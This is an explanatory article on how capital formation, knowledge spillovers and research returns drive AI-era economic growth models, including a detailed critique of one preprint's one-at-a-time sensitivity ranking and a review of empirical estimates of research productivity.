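# Sensitivity of AI-driven economic growth models to capital, spillover and research parameters

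## Growth models with AI and the parameters that drive them

An economic growth model is a small set of equations that links an economy's output to its machines, workers and technology over time. Economists have long used such models to explain why income per person in a country like the United States grows by about 2% a year. More recently, they have used them to study what happens if artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work that people now do, including research. The results range from slightly faster growth to output that, in the model, becomes infinite at a finite date. Much of this range comes from a few parameters, which are numbers the modeller must choose before the equations can produce a forecast. Sensitivity analysis identifies which parameters have the most effect on the results.

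Suppose a finance ministry plans to subsidise data centres instead of research grants, based on a model's growth forecast for 2040. The ministry needs to know which of the model's parameters would change the forecast most if its value turned out to be wrong, and whether the plan would change as well. If correcting a parameter doubled the returns on both data centres and grants, for example, the forecast would change a great deal but the choice between them would not.

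In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress would keep accelerating without further growth in human labour or computing power if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI models' capability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the current figure at 9%, but stress that the uncertainty is vast and that the figure has been rising.

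### A small model

Three equations are enough to show how such numbers work. The first is for output:

Y = K^α (A L)^(1−α)

Y is a year's output, K the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers), L the number of workers who make goods, and A the stock of ideas. When capital rises by 1%, output rises by α%, where α is the capital share, about one third. Because A multiplies L, a 1% increase in either has the same effect on output. Total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of capital and labour, is A^(1−α).

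Capital grows through saving and shrinks through wear:

dK/dt = sY − κK

The left side is the change in capital over time, s is the share of output that people save and invest, and κ is the share of the capital stock that wears out each year.

New ideas come from research:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

Economists call this the ideas production function. R is research input, for now the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ, the returns to research, is the percentage rise in new ideas from 1% more research input at a given moment. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. At λ = 0.75, for example, doubling the number of researchers produces 68% more new ideas. The exponent φ, the knowledge spillover parameter, measures how the existing stock of ideas affects the production of new ones. Existing ideas make new ones easier to find if φ is positive,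 and harder to find if it is negative, because people have already made the easy discoveries.

Many papers write the same equation for the growth rate of ideas instead of the number of new ones, which gives (dA/dt)/A = δ R^λ A^(−β) with β = 1 − φ. Jones (2021) acknowledges switching between the two forms in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. They are equivalent but can be read differently. At φ = 0.5, old ideas help produce new ones, and doubling the stock raises the yearly number of new ideas by 41%. But that number would have to double to keep the growth rate steady, so ideas are still getting harder to find in proportional terms, and β is positive.

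The long-run growth rate follows in two steps. Call the growth rate of ideas g, so that g = δ R^λ A^(φ−1). For g to stay constant, the right-hand side has to stay constant too. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, then R^λ grows at λn, while A^(φ−1) shrinks at (1−φ)g. The two must cancel:

g = λn / (1−φ)

This holds for φ below 1. Jones reads the aggregate American data as roughly consistent with φ = −2 if λ = 1, though there are many other estimates. With those values and a research workforce growing at n = 1% a year, ideas grow by 1% ÷ 3, or about 0.33% a year, and in the long run income per person grows at the same rate. The divisor is 3 because of how quickly research gets harder. When the stock of ideas doubles, the same researchers produce a quarter as many new ideas, which are added to a stock twice as large, so the growth rate falls to an eighth. Restoring it would take eight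 times as many researchers.

Growth of this kind is semi-endogenous, meaning that it comes from research but, without automation, continues only if the number of researchers keeps growing. The relevant n is worldwide. As Jones points out, nobody thinks that Luxembourg or Singapore grows only through ideas invented at home.

### Levels and growth rates

The saving rate s does not appear in the formula for g, but it does affect income. In the long run, capital grows as fast as output, at rate g + n, so the second equation gives a capital-to-output ratio of s/(g + n + κ). Substituting this ratio into the first equation shows that income per person is proportional to the ratio raised to the power α/(1−α). If α is one third, the exponent is 0.5, so raising the saving rate by 1% (from 20% of output to 20.2%) permanently raises income per person by about 0.5% without changing long-run growth. The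 result goes back to Robert Solow's 1956 model, in which, according to a 1990 working paper by Romer, Mankiw and Weil, the rates of saving and population growth determine the steady-state level of income per person.

The elasticity of 0.5 assumes that research needs only people. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, assume that research also uses money for laboratories, data and trials, and derive the corresponding elasticity. If 1% more research spending yields 0.5% more ideas, and α and φ keep the values above, their formula gives 0.8 because saving funds research as well as machines. The long-run growth rate still does not depend on s.

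When each is raised by a tenth, the saving rate has a larger effect on income in 2040 than the growth rate of the research workforce (n), but it ranks last for long-run growth, on which it has no effect. If saving rises from 20% to 22% of output, with 5% of capital wearing out each year, growth immediately rises by about 0.2 percentage points. That increase fades with a half-life of about 16 years, leaving income about 1.7% higher after ten years and eventually 4.9% higher than it would have been. If n rises from 1% to 1.1%, long-run growth rises by 0.03 percentage points, which adds at most a third of a per cent to income after ten years. The income gain from faster workforce growth takes at least 140 years to overtake the gain from higher saving.

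Level effects can be large, as the American record shows. Of the roughly 2% annual growth in income per person since the 1950s, Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points to population growth, the one source that can last. Rising education accounts for 0.5 points, and a growing share of people doing research for about 0.7. Most of the rest comes from more people in work and a better match of people and capital to jobs. All the sources except population growth have limits, but together they produced more than 80% of the growth over half a century.

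The parameter φ also affects how soon the long-run formula becomes a useful guide. Jones considers an economy where the growth rate of ideas is falling from 2% a year to a long-run rate of 1%. Closing half of that gap takes 14 years if β = 3 (φ = −2) and 203 years if β = 0.2, the value Jones reports for computer chips.

### Where AI enters

AI can replace labour in making goods, and the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. (In Jones's paper, σ instead denotes how strongly ideas raise output.) When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits total output. In the output equation above, σ equals 1. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, take σ between capital and labour to be at most 1 today and then consider the opposite extreme, in which machines can do everything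 a worker does. Output is then bK plus whatever people add, where b is what one unit of capital produces in a year without labour. As capital accumulates, the human contribution becomes a negligible share of output and growth approaches sb − κ.

The growth rate now depends on the saving rate. If b is 0.5, s is 20% and κ is 5%, the economy grows at 5% a year, and raising s to 22% lifts growth to 6%. Raising the saving rate by a tenth therefore raises the growth rate permanently by a fifth, whereas in the original model it had no effect on long-run growth. Anyone who ranks parameters with σ held at 1 will therefore conclude that saving is irrelevant to long-run growth, which is true only when σ is 1.

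When AI replaces only some labour, the gain comes from moving tasks from people to machines, whose productivity improves faster. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that in key American sectors, capital's productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's.

AI can also replace researchers. R in the ideas equation then stands for machines, which grow with output at rate g + n, while the number of people grows only at n. Substituting this into the growth formula gives g = λ(g + n)/(1−φ), so g = λn/(1−φ−λ). With λ = 1 and φ = −2, growth rises from n/3 to n/2, the figure Trammell and Korinek report. When n is 1%, this is a rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, a modest change for the complete automation of science. Trammell and Korinek add that the change could come with a burst of much faster growth while capital pours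 into research, and that automated research could speed up the automation of everything else.

Finally, AI is capital, which investment can increase much faster than any population grows. The preprint *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* treats the growth rate of AI capital, g_M, as given. If g_M exceeds n and the AI does not improve in quality, ideas grow in the long run at λg_M/(1−φ). If AI capital grows at 10% a year, the formula gives idea growth of 3.3% a year, ten times the rate without AI.

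This result depends almost entirely on the assumed value of g_M. With ideas growing at 3.3% and the population at 1%, output grows at about 4.3%, so paying for AI capital that grows at 10% would take an ever larger share of income unless its price kept falling by more than 5% a year. Chip prices have fallen faster than that, so the case is not absurd, but the forecast then depends on an unstated assumption about the price of computing. If the price is constant, AI capital can grow only as fast as output, so g_M is 1.5% and the formula gives the same 0.5% that Trammell and Korinek found.

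### Two feedback loops

Replacing people with machines in these equations creates a feedback loop, because something the economy produces becomes an input to producing more of it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a technological feedback loop, in which better ideas speed up research, from an economic one, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

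*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the simplest version of the technological loop. If AI does all the research, research input R is computing power C times the efficiency of AI software A, or R = CA. Substituting this into the ideas equation changes the exponent on A from φ to φ + λ, even if computing power stays fixed. With φ = −2 and λ = 1, the new exponent is −1, so each doubling of efficiency halves the absolute pace of further gains and growth slows. With φ = 0.8, which corresponds to the β of 0.2 for computer chips, and the same λ, the exponent is 1.8 and growth accelerates.

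In the economic loop, more capable AI raises output, which funds the chips and data that make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that "output" can mean a nation's GDP or a single AI company's revenue, and that the company-level loop is clearly running already. They expect the economy-wide loop to run more slowly.

They also give the rule that the strength of any such loop is the product of the elasticities along it. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI raises the output of new algorithmic improvements by 0.8%, the loop has a strength of 0.4, to which one adds φ, the direct effect of old ideas on new ones. Because the elasticities are multiplied, a 10% error in any of them produces a 10% error in the strength of the loop. The link that researchers have measured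 worst therefore deserves the most attention. For AI research, that may well be the effect of capability on research, since Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on how much computing power AI companies spend on running models as researchers.

Elasticities do not measure how long each pass through the feedback loop takes. Ord calls this the generation time and proves that output cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ordinary differential equations, including the ones above for capital and ideas, have no such delay.

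### Three things called spillover

In the ideas equation, spillover means φ, the effect of past ideas on new ones. Economists also use the word for the benefit one research field gets from advances in another, as when better chips speed up software research. A model with a single stock of ideas cannot represent this second kind of spillover, so Davidson and colleagues model a network of research sectors.

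Trammell and Korinek observe that the research workforce behind semiconductors has grown a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which implies a ratio λ/(1−φ) of about 5 if chip research does not benefit from progress in other industries. If part of the progress came from, say, optics or materials science, attributing all of it to chip researchers makes the estimate of φ too high.

"Spillover" also refers to the benefit that one firm's research brings to other firms that did not pay for it. This benefit depends on what economists call nonrivalry, which means that many people can use the same idea at once. In Jones's example, a million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the code for a spreadsheet program only once. The small model includes this effect at full strength, because everyone uses every idea in A from the day it is discovered, so the model has no parameter for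 the effect's size. The usual argument for subsidising research depends on this effect, because a firm that captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries will do too little research. The value of φ does not by itself determine whether that argument holds.

### Three things called capital formation

A claim that growth is sensitive to "capital formation" may refer to the saving rate s, a decision about how much to consume now. It may instead refer to the share of investment spending that ends up as working capital, ξ, the rest going on cancelled projects, idle chips or data centres that wait for a grid connection. With ξ included, the capital equation reads

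dK/dt = ξsY − κK

Since s and ξ appear only as a product, raising either by a tenth increases long-run income by the same 4.9%, and a sensitivity table will show identical entries for them. Their effects on consumption differ, however. Raising saving from 20% to 22% cuts the share of output left for consumption from 80% to 78%, so long-run consumption rises by only 2.3%. Raising ξ by a tenth leaves that share unchanged, so consumption rises by the full 4.9%. Le Van and colleagues also separate saving from capital, but they do so by sending a fixed fraction of saving to research. That fraction produces ideas instead of machines, so it should not be counted as waste.

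The remaining meaning of ξ is adjustment costs, the extra cost of building fast. Doubling the number of data centres in one year costs more per data centre than doubling it in ten, because builders, transformers and chip factories are in short supply. These costs hardly matter in the small model's steady state, where investment has to replace or add only about 6% of the capital stock each year. But AI capital is growing much faster. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the stock of computing power in Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that speed, ξ is unlikely to be constant, because the share of spending that becomes usable capital falls as spending rises. A forecast that holds ξ fixed will therefore predict the new capacity too early.

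## Ranking parameters by changing one at a time

Before estimating a parameter such as ξ more precisely, a modeller needs to know how much an error in it would change the model's results. One way to check is one-at-a-time analysis, which changes a single parameter while keeping all the others at their baseline values. It is the most popular kind of sensitivity analysis in the modelling literature, according to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, a paper that argues against the method.

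### The procedure

The modeller first chooses an outcome and a date, such as the growth rate in 2050, and runs the model at its baseline values. The next step is to raise one parameter by a fixed percentage, often 20%, and run the model again, then to lower it by the same percentage and run it a third time. The sensitivity elasticity is the percentage change in the outcome divided by the percentage change in the parameter:

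E = (y₊ − y₋) / (0.4 y₀)

Here y₀ is the baseline outcome, y₊ and y₋ are the outcomes after the rise and the fall, and 0.4 is the distance between +20% and −20%. If baseline growth is 4.2% and a 20% change in ξ moves it by 0.4 percentage points either way, a little over 9% of its baseline value, the elasticity is about 0.47. After repeating this for every parameter, the modeller sorts them by the absolute value of E.

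The values y₊ and y₋ are worth keeping as well as the average, which doesn't show whether raising or lowering a parameter has the larger effect. In the long-run formula g = λn/(1−φ), raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases growth by 25%, but lowering it to 0.4 reduces growth by only 17%, for an average elasticity of 1.04.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, give several reasons why modellers like changing one parameter at a time. Any change in the result must come from the parameter that was changed, the model is less likely to crash, and the modeller stays close to a baseline that feels safe. But the method leaves most combinations of values untried. If the possible values of ten parameters form a ten-dimensional box, all the runs lie within the largest ball that fits inside it, and that ball fills only 0.25% of the box. For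 seven parameters, it fills 3.7%. Harenberg, Marelli and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis for economic models*, instead rank parameters by how much of the variance in the results each one explains.

Saltelli and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty analysis, which estimates how uncertain a prediction is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that uncertainty. Economists often conflate the two. An elasticity alone is not enough for either, because it contains no information about how wrong the parameter is likely to be.

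### A ranking of seven parameters

The Research Square preprint *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* applies the procedure to a model in which people and AI do research together. Its ideas equation is the familiar one, with research input

R = L_A + ηM

where L_A is the number of human researchers, M is the stock of AI capital and η is AI efficiency, the number of researchers that one unit of AI capital can replace. Efficiency depends on accumulated computing power, C, and on whether AI capital has reached a critical mass, M*:

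η = η̄ × C^0.08 × min(1, M/M*)

Base AI efficiency, η̄, is 1, so at full efficiency a unit of AI capital does the work of one researcher. The compute exponent is 0.08, and the critical mass is 3 million units. The economy starts with half a million units and passes the critical mass after about 46 years.

The preprint varies seven parameters by 20% in each direction and reports these elasticities of growth:

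| Parameter | Baseline | In 2050 | After 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital formation efficiency (ξ) | 0.5 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Knowledge spillovers (φ) | 0.5 | +0.43 | +0.48 |
| Research returns (λ) | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Base AI efficiency (η̄) | 1.0 | +0.31 | +0.68 |
| Critical mass (M*) | 3 million | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| Depreciation of AI capital | 2% a year | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| Compute exponent | 0.08 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

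The outcome is labelled TFP growth, but the figures match the growth rate of A. In the small model, TFP grows two thirds as fast as A. This constant factor cancels out of an elasticity, so the ranking is the same for both measures.

The preprint concludes that policies for AI investment and research collaboration could have large effects in the near term, and that fundamental AI research matters more later.

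### Why higher research returns seem to slow growth

In the table, a higher λ reduces growth by almost as much as better capital formation increases it. This is odd, because a higher λ means that extra researchers add more new ideas. The preprint attributes the reduction to stronger diminishing returns to research, but a higher λ means weaker diminishing returns, and it raises growth in the long-run formula.

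This follows arithmetically from the model's starting values. Initial computing power is 0.1 in the model's units and AI capital is 0.5 million, so initial efficiency is 0.1^0.08 × 0.5/3.0 = 0.139. AI therefore contributes 0.139 × 0.5 = 0.069 million researcher equivalents. The reported AI share of research is 40.9%, so total research input is about 0.17 million.

Research input R is measured in millions, so its initial value is 0.17. Because R is below one, raising its exponent λ makes R^λ smaller. Moving λ from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies R^λ by 0.17^0.1 = 0.84, which cuts initial growth by about 16%. The reported stocks imply that R is only about 0.57 by 2050, so the direct effect of raising λ is still negative.

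If the same researchers are counted in thousands, R becomes 170, and the constant δ has to be rescaled by a factor of 1000^0.5, or about 32, to leave the baseline unchanged. The economy is the same, but moving λ from 0.5 to 0.6 now multiplies R^λ by 170^0.1 = 1.67, so initial growth rises by 67%. When researchers are counted individually, the same change in λ more than triples initial growth.

These experiments differ in the team size whose output δ holds fixed. When R is in millions, δ is the output of a million researchers at a given stock of ideas. A team of 170,000 is smaller than that, so raising λ reduces the number of ideas it produces. When R is in thousands, δ is the output of 1,000 researchers, and raising λ increases the number of ideas the same team produces. The effect of changing only λ therefore depends on the unit of R, which has to be specified.

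A footnote in the preprint attributes the compute exponent's slightly negative elasticity in 2050 to this effect, because accumulated computing power (C) is then 0.32, below one. The exponent's direct effect on growth is λ × AI's share of research × the exponent × ln C, or 0.5 × 0.77 × 0.08 × (−1.14) = −0.035, close to the reported −0.03. If computing power were measured in units a million times smaller, with η̄ rescaled to keep the baseline, ln C would be 12.7 and the direct effect +0.39. The compute exponent, which ranks last, would then rank above base AI efficiency. The same explanation fits λ, but the preprint does not apply it there.

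Economists know this problem from production functions. *Getting normalization right* (Cantore and Levine, 2012) examines functions with a constant elasticity of substitution, the usual way to let σ differ from 1. The "share" parameters in those functions depend on the units of the inputs, so they are not really shares, and calibrating them requires stating the units. Varying σ while holding such parameters fixed therefore risks the same mistake as with λ.

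### Resetting the constant

The remedy is to reset δ every time λ changes, so that baseline growth today stays the same. The curve then tilts around the actual number of researchers. This is in the spirit of one of Cantore and Levine's solutions, which writes the production function in terms of deviations from a reference point. With R₀ and A₀ for today's values and g₀ for today's growth rate of ideas, the ideas equation becomes

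g = g₀ (R/R₀)^λ (A/A₀)^(φ−1)

Only ratios appear, so the units drop out.

A simplified rerun gives an idea of how much this changes the ranking. Suppose research input rises at a steady rate from 0.17 to 0.57 million over the 25 years, as the reported stocks imply, whatever the values of λ and φ. Then growth in 2050 has an exact solution:

g = g₀ × 3.34^λ / (1 + (1−φ) g₀ S)

S is the sum of (R/R₀)^λ over the 25 years, which is 34.3 when λ = 0.5. Starting from the preprint's initial growth rate of 4.6%, the calculation gives 4.7%. It gives 4.3% when λ = 0.4 and 5.1% when λ = 0.6, so the elasticity with respect to λ is about +0.46. Without the reset, the same calculation gives an elasticity of −0.04. The preprint's elasticity of −0.40 is more negative, at least partly because slower growth in the full model also leaves less money for AI capital.

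The simplified rerun gives an elasticity of +0.44 for φ, close to the reported +0.43. The reset makes no difference to φ if the stock of ideas starts at 1, since 1 raised to any power is 1. The published table therefore seems to compare a change in φ that leaves initial growth the same with a change in λ that alters it. When λ, φ and ξ are treated the same way, their elasticities are about 0.46, 0.44 and 0.47, which are too close to rank.

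After the reset, the results still depend on the reference date, which the modeller has to choose. *Normalization in Production Functions* (2019) notes that the reference point is also a free choice for production functions. If a modeller fixed growth in 2050 instead of today's growth, λ would have no effect on growth in 2050. Today is a sensible choice if today's growth is what people can measure, but the modeller should state that choice with the results.

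The reset also makes today's growth rate a parameter. In the simplified rerun its elasticity is +0.56, larger than that of any of the seven parameters in the 2050 ranking, but the preprint does not vary it. The preprint describes the 4.6% starting rate as a calibration target meant to capture the acceleration from recent AI deployment, not as an observed statistic, and gives trend growth of 1.1% for 2024. Starting the simplified calculation at 1.1% produces growth of only 1.7% in 2050.

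The reset also doesn't make it reasonable to move λ alone. Data on past research often determine the ratio λ/(1−φ) more precisely than either λ or φ, as with the semiconductor figure of 5 in the previous section. If the evidence fixes the ratio, raising λ by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.6, requires raising 1−φ by 20% as well, to 0.6. Together, these changes nearly cancel out, changing growth in 2050 by less than half of 1%, even though each parameter looks important when moved alone.

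### Varying φ or 1 − φ

The choice between φ and β = 1 − φ also affects the ranking, because a 20% change in one is not a 20% change in the other. For long-run growth, λn/(1−φ), the elasticity with respect to φ is φ/(1−φ), while with respect to β it is always −1:

| φ | β | Elasticity with respect to φ | Elasticity with respect to β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | +4 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
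| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.67 | −1 |

At φ = 0.8, the value that corresponds to Jones's figure for computer chips, spillovers rank well above λ, whose elasticity is 1, if φ is the parameter varied, but equal to it if β is varied. At φ = 0, the parameter appears not to matter, but only because a 20% change leaves it at zero. At φ = −2, Jones's reading of the aggregate American data, multiplying φ by 1.2 takes it to −2.4, which makes ideas harder to find, so the sign of the effect reverses.

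The elasticities for φ and β have the same size and opposite signs when φ is 0.5, which is close to the preprint's baseline. The appendices give φ as 0.5 in one place and 0.52 in another. At 0.52, the reported elasticity of +0.43 for φ converts to −0.40 for β, the same size as the published elasticity for λ. Using β instead of φ would therefore have tied second and third place.

Modellers can avoid this by reporting the effect of a specific change in such parameters, for instance from φ = 0.5 to φ = 0.3, instead of a percentage change. The corresponding change in β, from 0.5 to 0.7, then has the same effect by construction. Modellers also have to explain why the change they chose is plausible.

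### Changing the horizon

Base AI efficiency, η̄, climbs from fourth place in 2050 to first after 80 years. The factor M/M* multiplies efficiency, so a 1% rise in η̄ raises efficiency by 1% whether the factor is 0.4 or 1. The climb therefore cannot be due to M/M* no longer holding efficiency down once AI capital has passed its critical mass, which is the preprint's explanation.

A better explanation is AI's growing share of research. In 2050 AI does 77% of research, so a 1% rise in η̄ directly increases research input by 0.77% and new ideas by half that, about 0.38%. After 80 years AI does 99%, and the direct effect on new ideas is 0.50%. The reported elasticities of 0.31 and 0.68 also include indirect effects. Faster growth in earlier years makes each further percentage increase in ideas harder to achieve, but it also funds more AI capital.

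At the 80-year horizon, the elasticity for λ should also have changed sign. By then the model has about 20 million units of AI capital and accumulated computing power of 5.5, which puts research input near 23 million. Because that is well above one, a higher λ should speed up growth even in the preprint's own units. If research input rises steadily between the reported dates, the elasticity is about +0.9 without any reset, compared with the published figure of −0.45.

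The published 80-year elasticity for the compute exponent is +0.81 in a footnote but +0.03 in the table, and the text accompanying the table gives +0.81 for year 200 instead. The direct effect after 80 years is 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.08 × ln 5.5, or about +0.07, so the table is far more credible than the footnote. Even at year 200, with computing power at about 50, the direct effect is only +0.16, and feedback would have to multiply it by five to reach +0.81. An 80-year elasticity of +0.81 would rank the compute exponent first instead of last.

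Over long horizons, a 20% step can also take the model from one kind of growth to another. The preprint's proofs imply that growth becomes explosive once AI's share of research exceeds (1−φ)/(1.08λ), which is 93% at the baseline. With λ at 0.6, the required share falls to 77%. With λ at 0.4, it is above 100%, so explosive growth is impossible. An elasticity averaged from these two runs doesn't describe how the model behaves in either one.

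### Equal steps and unequal uncertainty

A 20% step is convenient, but it treats every parameter as equally uncertain. If one of them is known to within 5% and another only to within 50%, the second can do much more damage to a forecast despite a smaller elasticity. Multiplying each elasticity by the parameter's standard error, a measure of its likely estimation error, corrects for this. The preprint gives standard errors for four of the seven parameters from its calibration to 2024–2025 targets:

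| Parameter | Elasticity in 2050 | Standard error | Effect on 2050 growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital formation efficiency | +0.47 | 20% | 9.4% |
| Depreciation of AI capital | −0.12 | 50% | 6.0% |
| Base AI efficiency | +0.31 | 18% | 5.6% |
| Critical mass | −0.23 | 17% | 3.8% |

The last column shows absolute values as a percentage of the growth rate, so 9.4% means about 0.4 percentage points. Depreciation moves from last of the four parameters to second. A government statistician would therefore learn more from measuring how fast AI chips and models become obsolete than the original ranking suggests.

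The preprint obtained these standard errors by adding 10% random noise to each calibration target and recalibrating 500 times, not from the scatter of real data. The 10% is an assumption, and doubling it would roughly double the errors.

The four parameters in the table are also the only source of spread in the published uncertainty band. The preprint draws 500 random sets of values for them using their standard errors, runs the model for each set, and reports median growth of 4.2% in 2050 with a 95% range of 3.5–5.4%.

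The elasticities allow a rough check of the published band. If the four errors are independent, their combined effect is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 13% of the growth rate, or 0.55 percentage points. The 95% range extends nearly two standard errors either way, from 3.1% to 5.3%. The published band is about as wide, so it is roughly what four moderately uncertain parameters should produce.

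The band is so narrow because it omits φ and λ. They rank second and third in the preprint's table, and economists disagree about φ by far more than 20%. Using Jones's values, φ = −2 and λ = 1, in the simplified calculation, with the same initial growth and research input, gives growth of 2.0% in 2050, compared with 4.7% at the preprint's values and well below the bottom of the band. The full model would probably give a lower result still, since slower growth would leave less output to invest in AI capital.

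The "conservative scenario" has the same gap. According to the preprint, it assumes pessimistic values for all key parameters at once, and growth still reaches 3.3% in 2050. But the scenario changes only the compute exponent, base AI efficiency and the critical mass. It leaves ξ, φ and λ, the top three in the ranking, at their baselines. It therefore doesn't test whether growth still accelerates under pessimistic values of those three, which is where the claim is most likely to fail.

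### How much weight the preprint can bear

The 2050 elasticities for η̄ and M* in the ranking, +0.31 and −0.23, cannot both be right. Below the critical mass, these parameters enter the model only as the ratio η̄/M*, so raising one by 1% has the same effect as lowering the other by 1%, much as s and ξ were interchangeable in the small model. AI capital in 2050 is 1.2 million units, far below the critical mass of 3 million, so the two elasticities should be equal and opposite, apart from a small difference due to the 20% steps.

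The growth forecast has a similar problem. Between the start and 2050, research input rises by a factor of 3.3 and the stock of ideas by a factor of 2.8. With λ and φ at 0.5, the ideas equation implies growth of 5.0% in 2050, about 9% higher than at the start, but reported growth falls from 4.6% to 4.2%. Most of the acceleration relative to the historical 1% is therefore already present in the first year, when the calibration sets growth at 4.6%. Yet in a test against past data, the same calibrated model supposedly produces growth of 1.0% in 2024.

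Smaller errors support the same conclusion. The preprint estimates the compute exponent at 0.064 but uses 0.08 in the model, and it changes φ to 0.9 in the argument for research subsidies. The text ranks ξ first at both horizons, but the table ranks it second at 80 years. A proof about wages still contains the line "Wait, this suggests the premium falls, which contradicts Part 3!", followed by a second attempt at the argument.

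The ideas equation is standard and these errors do not discredit it, and the preprint discloses enough of its inputs for a reader to find them. But the preprint's elasticities are not evidence that capital formation matters more than spillovers or research returns, and forecasts should not use its 3.5–5.4% band as a measure of what economists know about growth in 2050. To use the model, a ministry would have to rerun it with δ reset, initial growth as an explicit parameter, and ranges for φ and λ taken from research data.

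## What the evidence says about returns to research and knowledge spillovers

Economists estimate λ and φ by fitting the ideas equation to data on research effort and the ideas it produced. Nobody can count ideas directly, so studies use TFP, patents or the performance of a technology such as computer chips as proxies. They usually measure research effort by spending or the number of researchers. Published estimates of φ range at least from −4.4 to 1.44, partly because studies used different measures.

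### What a growth record can determine

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that American TFP grew by an average of 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. If n now stands for the growth of research effort, the long-run formula g = λn/(1−φ) implies that λ/(1−φ), or λ/β, is 1.41 ÷ 5.15, about 0.27. Any pair of values with this ratio fits the two averages equally well. If λ is 1, φ has to be −2.65, which means past discoveries make new ones harder to find, but if λ is 0.2, φ has to be 0.27, which means they make new ones easier to find.

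The pairs give different answers once research effort leaves its trend. Suppose it doubles overnight and then goes on growing at 5.15% a year:

| | λ = 1, φ = −2.65 | λ = 0.2, φ = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth before the doubling | 1.41% | 1.41% |
| TFP growth just after it | 2.82% | 1.62% |
| Extra TFP after 10 years | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| Extra TFP after 25 years | 16% | 4.6% |
| Extra TFP eventually | 21% | 21% |

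The ratio determines how much the additional research eventually adds to TFP, and λ determines how soon. A forecast for 2050 needs both.

Separating λ from φ requires periods in which research effort changed sharply while the stock of ideas stayed roughly constant. US data contain few such periods. Erdil and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.974 between TFP and research effort, because both have mostly grown. By their rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective sample size by 1 − ρ², which reduces 67 years of data to about three observations. Estimating λ, φ and the constant δ requires at least four observations, even with the simplest kind of random noise.

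Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation anyway, choosing the values that made the observed path of TFP most likely. The best fit has β = 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51, and λ = 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. A 95% range for β runs from about 0.5 to 10, and the range for λ starts below zero. The estimate of the ratio λ/β is much more precise. When they repeated the fit 100 times on resampled data and excluded the six runs with a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress, the median ratio was 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056.

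Moving λ up by one standard error and β down by one gives a ratio of 0.74, and the opposite moves give 0.06. Each of the four values looks plausible on its own, but neither combination is close to the historical record. It is safer to set a range for the ratio from growth data and a range for λ from other evidence, then calculate φ as 1 − λ/ratio.

The six negative runs also raise doubt about whether measured research effort affects American TFP at all. If λ = 0 and φ = 1, TFP grows at a constant rate whatever researchers do, and Erdil and colleagues could not reject λ = 0 at the 5% level. They conclude that the data give only weak evidence of an effect. Most economists believe there is one, but they need other evidence for that belief, such as studies of particular firms and technologies.

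### The American economy and computer chips

The data behind these fits come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which is also the source of the two values of β used most often in growth models. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of ideas divided by the effective number of researchers. The effective number is research spending divided by a wage, which removes the part of the spending increase that only reflects higher pay. For the whole economy, the spending is investment in intellectual property from the national accounts, and the wage is the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

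For chips, Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or growth of 35% a year. They measure research effort by adding up research spending by Intel, Texas Instruments, Motorola and more than 25 other companies, using the semiconductor share of patents to decide how much of it to count. Research effort rose 18-fold from 1971, or 6.8% a year, while chips kept improving at the same pace. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives a ratio of 5.1, so β is about 0.2 if λ = 1.

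For the whole economy, they report a β of about 3.1, also assuming that λ = 1. (Dividing the average growth rates gives 3.65, because their own calculation is slightly different.) This is far above the 0.2 for chips mainly because TFP rose only 2.5-fold, while chips improved roughly three-million-fold. Research effort rose by more similar amounts, nearly thirtyfold in the economy and 18-fold in chips, and progress didn't speed up in either case. β is the exponent that connects the two changes: raising the improvement to the power β gives the increase in effort. Three million to the power 0.19 is about 18, and 2.5 to the power of about 3.6 is nearly 30.

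Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, objects to judging research by proportional growth and asks "why should that be the benchmark?" Measured by the number of transistors added each year, chip researchers have become more than 100,000 times as productive since 1971. The proportional and absolute descriptions are both correct and both follow from φ = 0.8, so a modeller can use the estimate without deciding whether ideas have "really" become harder to find. Erdil and colleagues suggest testing an output measure by whether it behaves as it should when research grows at a steady exponential rate, which is to eventually grow at a steady exponential rate too. If a series fails, its logarithm or exponential may pass.

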